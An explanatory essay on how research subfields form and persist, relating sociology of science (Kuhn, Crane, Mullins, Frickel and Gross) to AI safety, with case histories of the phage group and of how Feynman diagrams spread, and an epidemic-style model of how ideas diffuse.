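# How new technical AI safety subfields form and what keeps them going

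## What a research subfield is and how one forms

A research subfield is a group of researchers who share problems and methods, train newcomers and build on each other's results. It is smaller than a discipline such as physics or computer science. It often starts as a handful of people who exchange drafts, share a technique and keep a list of open questions. Sociologists, historians and philosophers have studied how such groups form since the 1960s, mostly in the natural sciences and in sociology itself. Over the past two decades, several subfields have formed within AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, and researchers there have borrowed some terms from those earlier studies to describe their own situation.

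Subfields have no natural boundaries. Chubin (1985), in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, a review of the sociological literature, listed fifteen names then in use for roughly the same thing as a subfield, from "research area" to "theory group", and warned that membership depends on who sets the boundary. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that the boundaries of AI safety affect which research gets priority and whose concerns enter institutional discussions. Most people in the field would probably agree that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to it, yet they often treat such projects as marginal.

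A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The numbers computed between input and output are the network's activations. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Because developers do not write the rules the network follows, nobody can simply read off what it will do in a new situation. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and today's chatbots are language models with further training. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats alignment as a core part of AI safety. He stresses that alignment researchers have the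 awkward task of showing that a system will not do something even under pressure, whereas most AI research shows that a system can do something.

### Paradigms, and fields without one

The word "paradigm" in its modern sense comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. On Kuhn's account, adherence to a paradigm drives a science forward in ordinary periods. One function of a paradigm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, is to supply puzzles for scientists to solve. Kuhn used the word loosely, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three senses, the broadest of which covers the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides daily work. Here a paradigm means the exemplary results and standards by which a community judges what counts as a problem and what counts as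 a solution.

Newton's mechanics is the standard example. Once Newton had derived the orbits of the planets from a law of gravitation, later astronomers knew to apply the same law to the moon, the tides and the comets, and to check the results against observation. They could expect each puzzle to have a solution that their colleagues would recognise. Kuhn called this kind of work "normal science". He also noticed that a group tends to gain specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum when it first adopts a paradigm.

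A field is pre-paradigmatic when its members do not yet agree on problems, methods or standards. People in AI alignment often describe their own field this way. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from a group working on agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents), says that the field has no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, though its researchers broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining. *Zoom In* (2020), an early article on the inner workings of neural networks, says that "there isn't a shared sense of how to evaluate work". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic returned to the point in 2024 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online publication. Researchers in a young field do not yet know, as those in a mature field do, which summary statistics to trust and where they mislead, so a respectable-looking number can hide what they are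 trying to study.

There is a little direct evidence that standards remain unsettled. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 percent. Only one person coded the papers, and without a matching sample of ordinary machine-learning papers, the result cannot show that alignment is unusual.

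Kuhn was describing the natural sciences when he wrote about paradigms, and he did not claim that the social sciences or the humanities develop in the same way. Calling alignment "pre-paradigmatic" describes a lack of agreement among its researchers. Alignment is partly engineering and partly philosophy, and it may never have a paradigm like the one Newton gave astronomers.

### Invisible colleges

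Kuhn's account did not explain how a paradigm spreads from its first few users to everyone else. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, gave part of an answer in 1963. Scientific literature was growing too fast for anyone to read, so active researchers in an area formed unofficial networks of up to about a hundred people, which Price called invisible colleges. *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) quotes his description of how they worked. Members mailed each other preprints, and even "pre-preprints" of results they expected to get. They travelled a circuit of research centres and summer schools, so that within a few years all the people who mattered had worked with each other. They were more loyal to the group than to the universities that paid them.

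The sociologist Diana Crane tested the idea in 1969 with a mail questionnaire to rural sociologists who had published on the spread of agricultural innovations. She reasoned that the area had a social organisation if its members had more ties with each other than with outsiders, and if some took part more than others. The blog post *Diana Crane* (2011) reports that eight of the 147 researchers had each written more than ten papers in the area, and all eight were still active in it. Another eleven had written between four and ten, and 33 "aspirants" had written fewer than four. The other 95 had left the area, including nine "defectors" who had published a fair amount and 86 "transients" who had published a little.

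The first criterion failed. Respondents named outsiders about as often as insiders, in a ratio of 51 to 49, but the outside contacts were scattered, and only one outsider was named more than ten times. The second criterion held up much better. A tie to at least one of the highly productive scientists was enough to bring a less productive one into a large network of influence. A small core of scientists held the area together. Nearly everyone could reach them, directly or through someone else, and they also supervised many of the students. A companion study, Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, found that about a third of the innovations in a sociological problem area appeared when only 5 percent of its eventual authors had published. Some of this is expected, since the first people to enter an area find the most unstudied questions.

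Crane went further in a 1972 book, arguing that areas without personal ties grow in a straight line and that areas with an invisible college follow a logistic curve, an S shape in which each new member helps to recruit others until growth levels off. This claim has held up less well than the core-and-periphery finding. Warren Hagstrom, in a review of the book that Chubin quotes, thought that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of the graphs just as well. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) called the model "in a sense, highly speculative" and the data very limited, because the studies observed each area at a single point in time, though she thought later work had mostly supported her.

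### Mullins's four stages

In *The development of a scientific specialty*, Mullins (1972) traced the history of the phage group, biologists who studied the viruses that infect bacteria, and drew from it a general sequence of stages by which specialties form. He followed four kinds of tie between scientists: serious discussion of current work, co-authorship, apprenticeship, and working in the same laboratory. As a subfield matures, more of these ties appear and they become harder to break. Harvey describes the stages in some detail.

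A subfield begins as a loose group of two or more established scientists who have come to see a problem in a new way, possibly without knowing of each other. None of them is training students in it, and for each it is one interest among several. Mullins called this the "normal" stage, an unfortunate name because the stage resembles Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic period far more than his normal science.

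A communication network appears when some of these people start to talk regularly, in pairs and threes, usually about one striking piece of work. Who talks to whom changes constantly, and hardly anyone thinks of them as a group. The network at this stage most resembles what Price called an invisible college, but is smaller. It develops further only if it has a research success, and the networks that do develop further tend to write some kind of programme statement setting out their goals and methods.

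In the cluster stage, members begin to see themselves as a group, and they and neighbouring researchers give it a name. Three or more researchers with doctorates, plus graduate students, gather at one or a few institutions, publish together and develop their own habits. Members, especially the students, have fewer contacts with outsiders. The cluster is still fragile because people come and go quickly and it depends on personal connections.

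A specialty, which is close to what "subfield" means here, exists once institutions train and recruit people into jobs defined by the work. By then the students have succeeded and moved elsewhere, so the group is no longer based in one place. Members know some of each other's results without knowing each other. Mullins thought groups lost their community spirit as a result of their success.

According to Mullins, most groups never get this far and leave no mark on science. The groups that get this far have a theoretical programme to guide them, while the others just move from one experiment to the next. A successful group also needs an organiser, a place to train students, and money. Harvey mainly objects that Mullins never asks how money and posts are distributed, and that Mullins claims generality on the basis of a few unsystematic illustrations. These objections seem right. The stages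 are useful for describing how far a subfield has developed, but much less useful for predicting where it will go.

### Why some movements win support

A later theory, set out in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005), centres on resources. It treats new research programmes as a kind of social movement, in which a group works together to change how a field thinks and, by definition, meets resistance from people already in the field. The theory has four propositions.

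1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it can get at key resources, such as research funding, jobs, equipment and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more places it has where members can meet potential recruits over a long period. Laboratories, departments, conferences and retreats all serve.
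4. Its success depends on whether members present their ideas in a way that speaks to the existing concerns of the field.

The second and third are the easiest to check, since an outsider can count grants, posts and graduate programmes. The fourth is harder to check because the usual evidence that a message resonated is that people joined, which is also what needs explaining. In the commentary *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a philosopher of social science doubts that the four add up to a "general theory" and would rather call them generalisations about helpful conditions, with little detail on how any particular institution or network produced the result.

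Scott Frickel has also been fairly modest about the theory. In the 2014 interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Luke Muehlhauser asked him what had become of it. Frickel replied that other scholars had mostly added to the framework and had not challenged it, and that as a recipe for changing a field it was "still under development". He said that case studies, by design, cannot yield general knowledge. A proper test would compare movements across disciplines, countries and decades. The obstacle was finding a systematic way to identify all the movements first, and data on journal publications might help with that.

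Frickel also theorised that the ideas that win are those whose champions organise support for them, and he called it largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. If he is right, a subfield's size or growth is poor evidence that its approach is correct.

### Three outcomes and their signs

Rapid growth is a steep rise, over a few years, in the number of people who work on a subfield's problems and build on its results. The number of new authors whom the founders neither taught nor worked with is a more reliable measure of this growth than the number of papers. Chubin reports the objection that growth curves may be artefacts of counting, and researchers can put a fashionable label on papers they would have written anyway.

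Fragmentation is a state in which groups working on the same questions do not read, test or build on each other's work. The observable sign is a lack of citations, replications and comparisons between the groups. Crane called the groups that cause fragmentation "schools". Unlike an invisible college, a school accepts its leader's ideas uncritically and may found its own journal, which lets it avoid outside referees. She thought the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner showed some of these traits.

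Co-authorship is a rougher measure. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers into AI safety and AI ethics, which covers fairness, accountability and present-day harms. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. Removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the figure to 89.7 percent, so collaboration between the communities depends on few people. The gap is real, but the two communities partly study different questions, and researchers can read each other's work without writing papers together. Of the authors in this network, 51 percent had used the vocabulary of both communities.

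Premature lock-in happens when a community concentrates on one approach before giving rivals a fair test, then stays with it because switching is hard. It is the hardest of the three to recognise because from outside it looks like the agreement that a good paradigm brings. Lock-in is a reasonable suspicion when most papers in a subfield came to use one method before anyone had compared it head-to-head with simpler alternatives. The suspicion is stronger if the method does badly in later comparisons and people keep using it because their software, training and reputations are tied to it.

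### Histories of the fields that succeeded

Nearly everything written about how subfields form concerns subfields that did form, which makes it easy to mistake a common condition for a cause. Suppose 100 small groups each try to found a subfield, 10 succeed, and all 10 had an energetic leader. Whether leadership predicts success depends on how many of the 90 failed groups also had such a leader, which a historian can't learn by studying only the successes. If 81 did, then 10 of the 91 groups with such a leader succeeded, a rate of 11 percent against 10 percent for all groups, and leadership would be almost useless as a predictor. If only 10 did, the rate would be 10 in 20, and leadership would be a strong predictor.

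Harvey makes a version of this criticism of researchers who study invisible colleges, saying that they assume rapid growth requires such colleges, look for them in areas that grew, and ignore failed attempts to connect ideas. Frickel and Gross did better by deliberately including failed movements among their examples. But a failed movement has to have been fairly large for anyone to write its history. A group that broke up when it was still a few pairs of people exchanging letters usually left no name to search for.

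## The phage group: a small network that agreed on what to study

Mullins built his four stages on the history of the phage group, a network of biologists and physicists, mostly in the United States, who from about 1940 studied bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The group wanted to know how a phage copies itself, and hoped to learn from this what a gene is. Phages suited the question because they multiply quickly and are easy to count. Half an hour after one particle infects a bacterium, the cell releases some 200 copies. On a plate covered with bacteria, each particle and its offspring clear a small, visible spot.

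The group's leader, Max Delbrück, was a theoretical physicist turned biologist, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. He came from Germany to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 to learn fruit-fly genetics, found the jargon too hard, and joined Emory Ellis, who was working on phage there. They infected bacteria and counted the virus particles at intervals, which showed how long one round of multiplication took and how many particles it produced. After a year Ellis went back to cancer research. The work could easily have ended there, because the two earlier researchers who had laid the foundations of modern phage research, Macfarlane Burnet and Martin Schlesinger, had left no students to carry it on. Schlesinger died in 1936, and Burnet changed fields soon afterwards.

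At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working in New York. Luria later said that probably nobody else was then using phage to answer the questions of molecular biology. Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis, became the third member in 1943. Delbrück was by then a physics instructor at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he could spend half his time on biology.

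### The fluctuation test

The best-known early result came from a disagreement about bacteria that survive a phage attack. When phage is added to a culture, nearly all the cells die, but resistant cells grow back after some hours or days. According to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes, many biologists thought contact with the virus had made the survivors resistant. Others thought a few cells had already become resistant by random mutation and the virus killed the rest. A direct test seemed impossible because the only way to find a resistant cell was to expose it to the virus.

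Luria's idea was to grow many separate cultures, each from a few cells, and compare how much the number of resistant cells varied. If contact causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, and the counts should differ only because of random sampling. Their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) should be about equal to the mean. If mutation causes resistance, the count depends on when the mutation occurs. A mutant that appears ten generations before the end leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, resistant descendants, while one that appears at the last division leaves hardly any. Most cultures should therefore have few resistant cells, and an occasional one should have a huge number.

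Luria wrote to Delbrück about this, and two weeks later Delbrück had a full mathematical theory. The experiments, published in 1943, clearly supported mutation. In one run, eleven of twenty separate cultures had no resistant bacteria and one had 107. Ten control samples from a single culture each had between 13 and 26.

Luck helped. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) point out in *Historical Highlight* that biologists have since found other ways bacteria resist phages, and that the results might have been harder to interpret with a different strain of bacterium.

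### The 1944 agreement

Until 1944 most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If one laboratory found that a phage multiplied in 20 minutes and another found 40, nobody could tell whether the results conflicted or the laboratories had used different viruses. Delbrück therefore negotiated what members called the "phage treaty", an agreement to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

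Because laboratories used the same virus and host, conflicting results between two of them pointed to a mistake or to something worth explaining. Bertani (2004) recalls in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century* that Delbrück also wanted precisely standardised techniques. Researchers adopted these too. In the preface to the phage textbook by Adams, one of the summer regulars, citing his chapter on methods is jokingly described as having become "almost like a ritual invocation". The citation saved researchers from having to describe the procedure again.

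The agreement left some room for choice. Most early studies used T2, but researchers later moved to its close relative T4. *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* gives two reasons for the change. Seymour Benzer chose T4 in the mid-1950s for his work on the fine structure of genes, and Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar produced a large collection of T4 mutants, which they shared freely. Researchers who worked on T4 could use these mutants instead of having to produce their own, as they would with another phage.

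### The summer course, the newsletter and the seminars

In 1945 Delbrück gave the first phage course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island where he and Luria had spent their summers since 1941. In a 1978 interview for Caltech, he credited the idea mainly to Luria, who thought phage research would not progress unless more people joined. Applicants had to pass a test of arithmetic and elementary calculus. Delbrück had tried teaching a similar course to Vanderbilt undergraduates but gave up because they could not divide 5 × 10⁷ by 3 × 10⁴.

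The course ran for 26 successive years and taught well over 400 students, including the physicist Leo Szilard. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, at least 30 of the some 130 people who took it in the first ten years became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is nearly a quarter, though some of them would surely have gone into the field anyway. Delbrück thought that only a few students became phage workers, and he saw a more modest benefit, that many more people could now understand the phage literature. According to a Caltech article on his Nobel Prize, nobody counted as a phage biologist without having taken the course.

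Between summers, members kept in touch through letters, visits and an informal newsletter, the Phage Information Service. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert L. Sinsheimer Papers, 1952-1976* lists issues from 1952 to 1966. *Phage Takes* quotes Delbrück as saying that the phage group "wasn't much of a group" except that its members all communicated with each other. He had copied its openness from the circle around the physicist Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Members were to tell each other what they were doing and thinking, and not to care who made a discovery first.

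They were also hard on each other. Ellis remembered that Delbrück's first comment on his growth curves was "I don't believe it". When many of the group spent the summer of 1949 at Caltech, Delbrück dominated several seminars a week and insisted that results fit logically into a hypothesis. The others criticized him too, at least in jest, and Blue Skies Bench Space reproduces a photograph of him "on trial" at the 1950 phage meeting. This kind of criticism probably stopped some bad work early, but it gave a lot of weight to Delbrück's taste. He had little patience with biochemistry. Looking back, he blamed any glibness or arrogance on "a personality defect" but thought his doubts about the field had been appropriate.

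### How large the group was

In Mullins's scheme of stages, the group was a communication network by 1943, with three central members and a few collaborators. The first phage meeting, at Nashville in 1947, still drew only eight people. Delbrück moved back to Caltech that year, and his laboratory there became the kind of base a cluster needs. By the late 1950s perhaps 100 people were doing basic phage research, including groups in Paris, Geneva and Copenhagen, so the work no longer depended on one place. Mullins's last stage, the specialty, begins at roughly that point. These dates are approximate because the stages overlap. Meeting attendance can also overstate the group's size. Cobb (2013) reports that 272 scientists came to a Cold Spring Harbor symposium in June 1953, but its subject was viruses in general.

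Mullins found that, up to 1953, about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology. Many of the physicists had probably read *What Is Life?*, a short book in which Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, praised Delbrück's early model of the gene and suggested that biology might reveal new laws of physics. Delbrück had not known the book was coming. Mullins also thought that a growing cluster probably needs someone with Delbrück's force of personality to create excitement, though one group is weak evidence for that.

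### What the standard viruses could not show

The T phages generally kill the cells they infect. Some other phages can lie dormant. Bacteria then pass the capacity to produce the virus to their descendants for many generations, until something triggers production and the cell bursts. Biologists call this lysogeny. Researchers had described it in the 1920s, but *The Contributions* (Loison, Gayon and Burian, 2017) reports that in the late 1940s most microbiologists still denied that it existed, and so did Delbrück. Their doubt was reasonable, because it was very difficult to show that a supposedly lysogenic culture did not simply contain some ordinary phage.

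André Lwoff, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, took up the problem in 1949. He preferred watching individual cells to doing statistics on populations, so he chose an unusually large bacterium, *Bacillus megaterium*, which was not on the American list. He and Antoinette Gutmann put a single cell in a tiny drop of liquid. Each time it divided, they moved one daughter to a new drop, for 19 generations, while checking that there was no free phage. The bacteria were still lysogenic at the end. If they had only been passing on particles stuck to the original cell, that cell would have needed at least 2¹⁹ (524,288) of them. This was impossible, so the bacteria had to be inheriting the means of making phage.

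Lwoff and Gutmann also saw single cells burst and release phage, an average of about 72 per cell. After a frustrating month of trying chemicals, Lwoff's group found that ultraviolet light could trigger the bursting. *Lysogenic Induction* describes how a whole culture burst together and released hundreds of phages per cell. Delbrück accepted the phenomenon and was soon studying a dormant phage with Jean Weigle.

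Bertani thinks that restricting materials and methods helps laboratories work together, but that too much restriction stifles new areas and delays some discoveries. Lysogeny is a good example, although the agreement was not the only cause of the delay, since microbiologists who had never adopted it were just as sceptical. The delay was also short, about five years from the agreement to Lwoff's experiments. It helped that the Paris and Caltech groups knew each other well. Delbrück had spoken at a 1948 meeting in Paris that drew Lwoff to the problem, and Élie Wollman, from Lwoff's laboratory, went to work with Delbrück.

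Uniform conditions also hid an effect of light. Bacteria and phages damaged by ultraviolet survive much better if they are then exposed to daylight. Luria, Delbrück and others had measured survival many times without noticing this, because they always kept the lighting the same. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco found the effect because they put their dishes near a window only some of the time. Delbrück called this the "Principle of Limited Sloppiness", which made Kelner furious.

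### How much the agreement contributed

The group's first successes came before the agreement. Delbrück and Ellis had worked out their growth experiment by 1939, and the fluctuation test appeared a year before the agreement. The agreement helped later, when more laboratories had to build on each other's measurements and mutants. *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages* credits the standard set of phages with making comparison between laboratories possible.

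It is much harder to say whether the agreement made the group grow, because the growth has other possible causes. The summer course began only a year later, Schrödinger's book came out at about the same time, and Caltech then gave Delbrück a professorship and a laboratory. There is also no comparable group that lacked such an agreement.

Delbrück's later career does offer a partial comparison. In the early 1950s he turned to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that bends towards light, and gathered a group around it. From 1965 he ran eight summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, which attracted just over 100 people in twelve years. The leader, the place and the focus on one organism were much the same, but *Phycomyces* research was never nearly as influential as phage research. A shared organism and a charismatic teacher were apparently not enough. The phage group also had a question that many people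 badly wanted answered and experiments that gave results within a day or two. Agreeing to study phage probably made an already promising subject more productive, but contributed less to its promise.

### The dispute over the group's importance

In 1966 members and friends of the phage group published *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a volume of reminiscences for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday. The title suggested that the group had founded all of molecular biology. John Kendrew, who had used X-rays to work out the structure of a protein, objected in a 1967 review that this left out a second, largely British school that studied the three-dimensional shapes of biological molecules. Gunther Stent, one of the volume's editors, replied in 1968. He accepted that there had been two schools and defended the phage group's place in the one concerned with genetic information.

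Later historians have widened the objection. Loison and colleagues show that the French contributions came out of very different traditions. Creager, in *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group*, follows the radioactive isotopes that researchers used in phage experiments, and argues that a history of tools presents the field's turning points differently than a history of ideas and institutions does. Even the discovery that genes can consist of DNA came from outside the group. Oswald Avery's team made it with pneumonia bacteria, and Delbrück learned of it from a letter Avery had written to his brother. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape*, a personal account by bacteriologists, credits molecular biology to Delbrück's group and the chemists around Arthur Kornberg, two groups that "hardly exchanged information".

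The best case for the phage group is the people it trained. Blue Skies Bench Space claims that almost every lineage of teachers and students in American molecular biology goes back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey. This is probably too generous, since most scientists have several teachers and can choose which one to trace. Still, the critics' examples are mainly discoveries made elsewhere, which do not count against the group's record of training molecular biologists.

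### Decline

The founders were willing to leave phage for other subjects. Delbrück moved to *Phycomyces*, and Dulbecco moved to animal viruses after a donor with shingles gave Caltech money to study them. In its 1968 annual report, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory asked whether its summer courses were still worthwhile or whether it should try something "more avant-garde". The phage course ended soon afterwards. Johnston writes in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* that by the mid-1970s, gene cloning and transposons (mobile pieces of DNA) were changing genetics, and the teaching had broadened to bacterial genetics.

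Funding for phage biology fell after researchers left the field. BEG News' *The Phage Manifesto* (2003), a petition for more funding, says that phage biology dominated molecular biology into the 1970s and had many federal grants. By 2003 only a handful of grants remained, mostly held by researchers late in their careers, and the National Institutes of Health planned to close the panel that reviewed most phage proposals. The petition attributes the decline partly to prominent scientists who had used phages as a tool for studying something else and left when they no longer needed it. Few young researchers had any training in the subject. Biologists knew a few classic phages in great detail but very little about the rest, including some that carry the toxins that cause human diseases.

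## Feynman diagrams: a tool that spread through personal contact

Phage researchers could learn their methods at a summer course, but theoretical physicists who wanted to use Feynman diagrams usually had to find someone who already used them. A Feynman diagram is a line drawing that stands for one term in a long calculation about particles. Richard Feynman, then at Cornell University, introduced the diagrams in 1948 for quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces. Their spread to other physicists is unusually well documented. The historian of physics David Kaiser describes it in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*. He and his colleagues went through journals page by page to find physicists who used the diagrams, and worked out whom they had learned from.

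### What the diagrams did

In QED, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light. They can exchange any number of photons, and a physicist has to add up the contributions of all the possibilities. Each extra photon multiplies a contribution by e², about 1/137, where e is the electron's charge in suitable units. Two-photon exchange therefore contributes less than a hundredth as much as one-photon exchange, so in principle physicists can stop after a few terms, which they call a perturbative calculation.

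In practice, physicists had trouble with anything beyond the simplest term. Many of the later terms came out as infinity, which makes no sense as an answer. There were also far too many terms. In the mid-1930s a student of Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, tried to calculate just the e⁴ terms of one problem and got hundreds. Some ran to four or five lines of algebra, and it was easy to confuse two of them or leave one out.

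Feynman's drawings kept track of the terms. A straight line shows an electron travelling from one point to another, and a wavy line shows a photon. The lines meet at a vertex, where the electron emits or absorbs the photon. Each kind of line stands for a particular mathematical expression, and each vertex contributes a factor of e. The physicist draws every distinct way the process can happen, writes the expression for each drawing and adds up the expressions. When two electrons exchange one photon, the drawing has two vertices, which gives e². When they exchange two photons, there are nine drawings, each with four vertices. Feynman then removed the infinities from the expressions one at a time, a step physicists call renormalization. Kaiser mentions a later calculation at Cornell that needed 891 diagrams.

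### A failed talk and a set of rules

Feynman first presented the diagrams in the spring of 1948, at a private meeting of 28 theorists at an inn in Pennsylvania. Julian Schwinger of Harvard lectured for most of the day on his own way of removing the infinities, which used no diagrams. Feynman's talk came late in the day and was rushed. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting to ask how the drawings fitted the established principles of quantum physics, and others asked what the rules were. Feynman could offer worked examples but no derivation, and nobody seems to have followed him.

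Even people close to Feynman stayed confused. Hans Bethe, his senior colleague at Cornell and an expert on QED, repeatedly asked him for coaching. Robert Marshak of the University of Rochester, who had heard the talk, had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers wrote each other longer and longer letters, trying to work out why they got different answers to what should have been the same calculation.

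Freeman Dyson had a much better chance to learn. He had studied mathematics in England and came to Cornell in 1947 to work with Bethe. He talked with Feynman throughout the spring of 1948, and that summer they drove across the country together. Dyson then went to a summer school in Michigan, where he could talk to Schwinger at length. By September he was the only person who had spent that much time with both Feynman and Schwinger.

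In two papers published in 1949, months before Feynman's own, Dyson showed that the methods of Feynman, Schwinger and the Japanese theorist Sin-Itiro Tomonaga were mathematically equivalent. He also gave step-by-step rules for drawing a diagram and turning it into an expression, and derived those rules from the underlying theory. Finally, he showed how to remove the infinities from any QED calculation. For years physicists cited Dyson's papers more often than Feynman's.

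### The postdocs from Princeton

The published rules were not enough to spread the diagrams. In the autumn of 1948 Dyson moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its new director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was turning it into a place where young theorists spent two years after their doctorates. Oppenheimer was sceptical about the diagrams and held Dyson up for several weeks, until Bethe intervened. Because a new building was not ready, Dyson and eleven other junior theorists shared one office for much of that autumn. He taught the others to use the diagrams and organised joint calculations.

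Two of them, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, calculated the strength of the electron's magnetism. In units where the simplest theory gives 1, they got 1.001147, which closely matched the latest measurements. Eight years later other physicists found mistakes in their algebra, but correcting them changed only the fifth decimal place.

The Princeton postdocs then took jobs around the United States and taught their own students. Between 1949 and 1954, 114 authors used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. The postdocs and the people they trained submitted more than four-fifths of these articles. Kaiser found that all but two of the other authors had dealt with Feynman directly. More than 80 percent of the authors were graduate students or postdocs when they started using the diagrams, and most older physicists did not bother to learn them.

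Preprints and lecture notes circulated too, but they rarely replaced a teacher. One of Dyson's first converts advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody from the Princeton network was there to help him. Selection probably explains some of the link between contact and use, since a department that hired a Princeton postdoc was likely already interested in this kind of physics. But it does not explain why experts who had the papers could not get the calculations to work.

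Ideas seem to travel with people in other fields too. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) found that faculty hiring helps research ideas spread between computer science departments. In simulations on the hiring network, ideas from prestigious universities could spread more widely than equally good ideas from elsewhere. Ideas in the simulations moved only through hiring, so the simulations may exaggerate the effect of prestige. Still, the Institute's standing may well have helped the diagrams spread.

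### Different uses in different places

Karplus and Kroll's calculation was exactly what Feynman had designed the diagrams for. Yet fewer than 20 percent of the *Physical Review* articles with diagrams in those years used them for such high-order QED calculations. More than half applied them to nuclear particles, where the method should not have worked. The number that plays the part of e² for nuclear forces is g², and experiments put it somewhere between 7 and 57. More complicated diagrams therefore contribute more than simple ones, and it is no use stopping after a few terms. Feynman warned the physicist Enrico Fermi in 1951: "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" (Mesons are one family of nuclear particles.)

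Physicists found other uses for the drawings. Some treated them as pictures of collisions, which helped them sort the dozens of new particles coming out of the accelerators. Others compared two processes by counting vertices, without calculating either. How students used the diagrams depended very much on their teacher. Kroll's students at Columbia followed Dyson's rules, Rochester students paid less attention to those rules, and Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley almost entirely dismissed them. Chew wanted to base a new theory on the diagrams, to replace the one Dyson had derived them from. Even the drawings came to look different, and a Cornell student's diagrams looked more like those of other Cornell students than like those from Columbia or Chicago.

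Physicists continued to read and build on each other's work, so this was not fragmentation. It looks somewhat more like lock-in. Many instructors set homework that asked students only to draw the right diagrams, without calculating anything, and the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson later wondered whether he and his colleagues had been "brainwashed by Feynman". But in 1973 three physicists discovered that the strong nuclear force becomes weak at very short distances, which finally gave perturbative calculations of it a sound basis. The habit of using the diagrams therefore turned out to be useful, though nobody in 1950 could have known it would.

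### Japan and the Soviet Union

Japanese physicists adopted the diagrams fastest. *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, including Kaiser, 2005) gives several reasons. Tomonaga's group already had similar methods. Japanese theorists began visiting Princeton again in 1948, and that year a new Elementary Particle Theory Group started an informal newsletter that also carried preprints. Japan's university system expanded tenfold from 1949, so young physicists trained in the new techniques could set up groups around the country.

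The number of physicists and government spending on physics were growing about as fast in the Soviet Union as in the United States. But the Cold War had cut off informal contact between American and Soviet physicists only months before Feynman and Dyson introduced the diagrams. Soviet physicists started using them later, and slowly at first. They caught up with the pace elsewhere only after 1955, when the "Atoms for Peace" programme allowed long visits between the two countries.

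This fits the idea that physicists needed personal contact, but contact was not the only difference. Lev Landau, the most influential theorist in Moscow, disliked the diagrams and would not allow discussion of them at his seminar. He told one interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. The late 1950s also brought better textbooks and new applications everywhere, so Soviet use might have risen then anyway. The individual histories are stronger evidence. Across all three countries, Bettencourt and colleagues know of only one case in which a few physicists learned the technique well enough from articles or textbooks alone.

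### A model borrowed from epidemiology

Bettencourt and colleagues used the counts of authors to test whether a technique spreads like a disease. The clearest version of their model is in Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*. It divides researchers into four groups. S are susceptible, meaning that they could take up the idea. E have been exposed to it and are learning it, I publish on it and can teach others, and R have stopped publishing on it. N is the total. The number in each group changes as follows:

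- dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N. Newcomers arrive at rate Λ, and susceptible researchers start learning when they meet active ones.
- dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N. Learners finish their training, either in the normal course of time or sooner through repeated contact.
- dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI. Those who finish start publishing, and some active researchers stop.
- dR/dt = γI. Those who stop join the retired group.

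The contact rate β is the number of people one active researcher would get started on the idea each year if everyone else were still susceptible. It combines how often people meet with how likely a meeting is to succeed. On average, an apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years and a researcher stays active for 1/γ years. Multiplying β by the active period gives R0 = β/γ, the number of people to whom one researcher would pass the idea over an active career, under the same assumption. If R0 is below 1, each active researcher recruits less than one replacement on average, and the idea dies out unless contact speeds up or people stay active longer.

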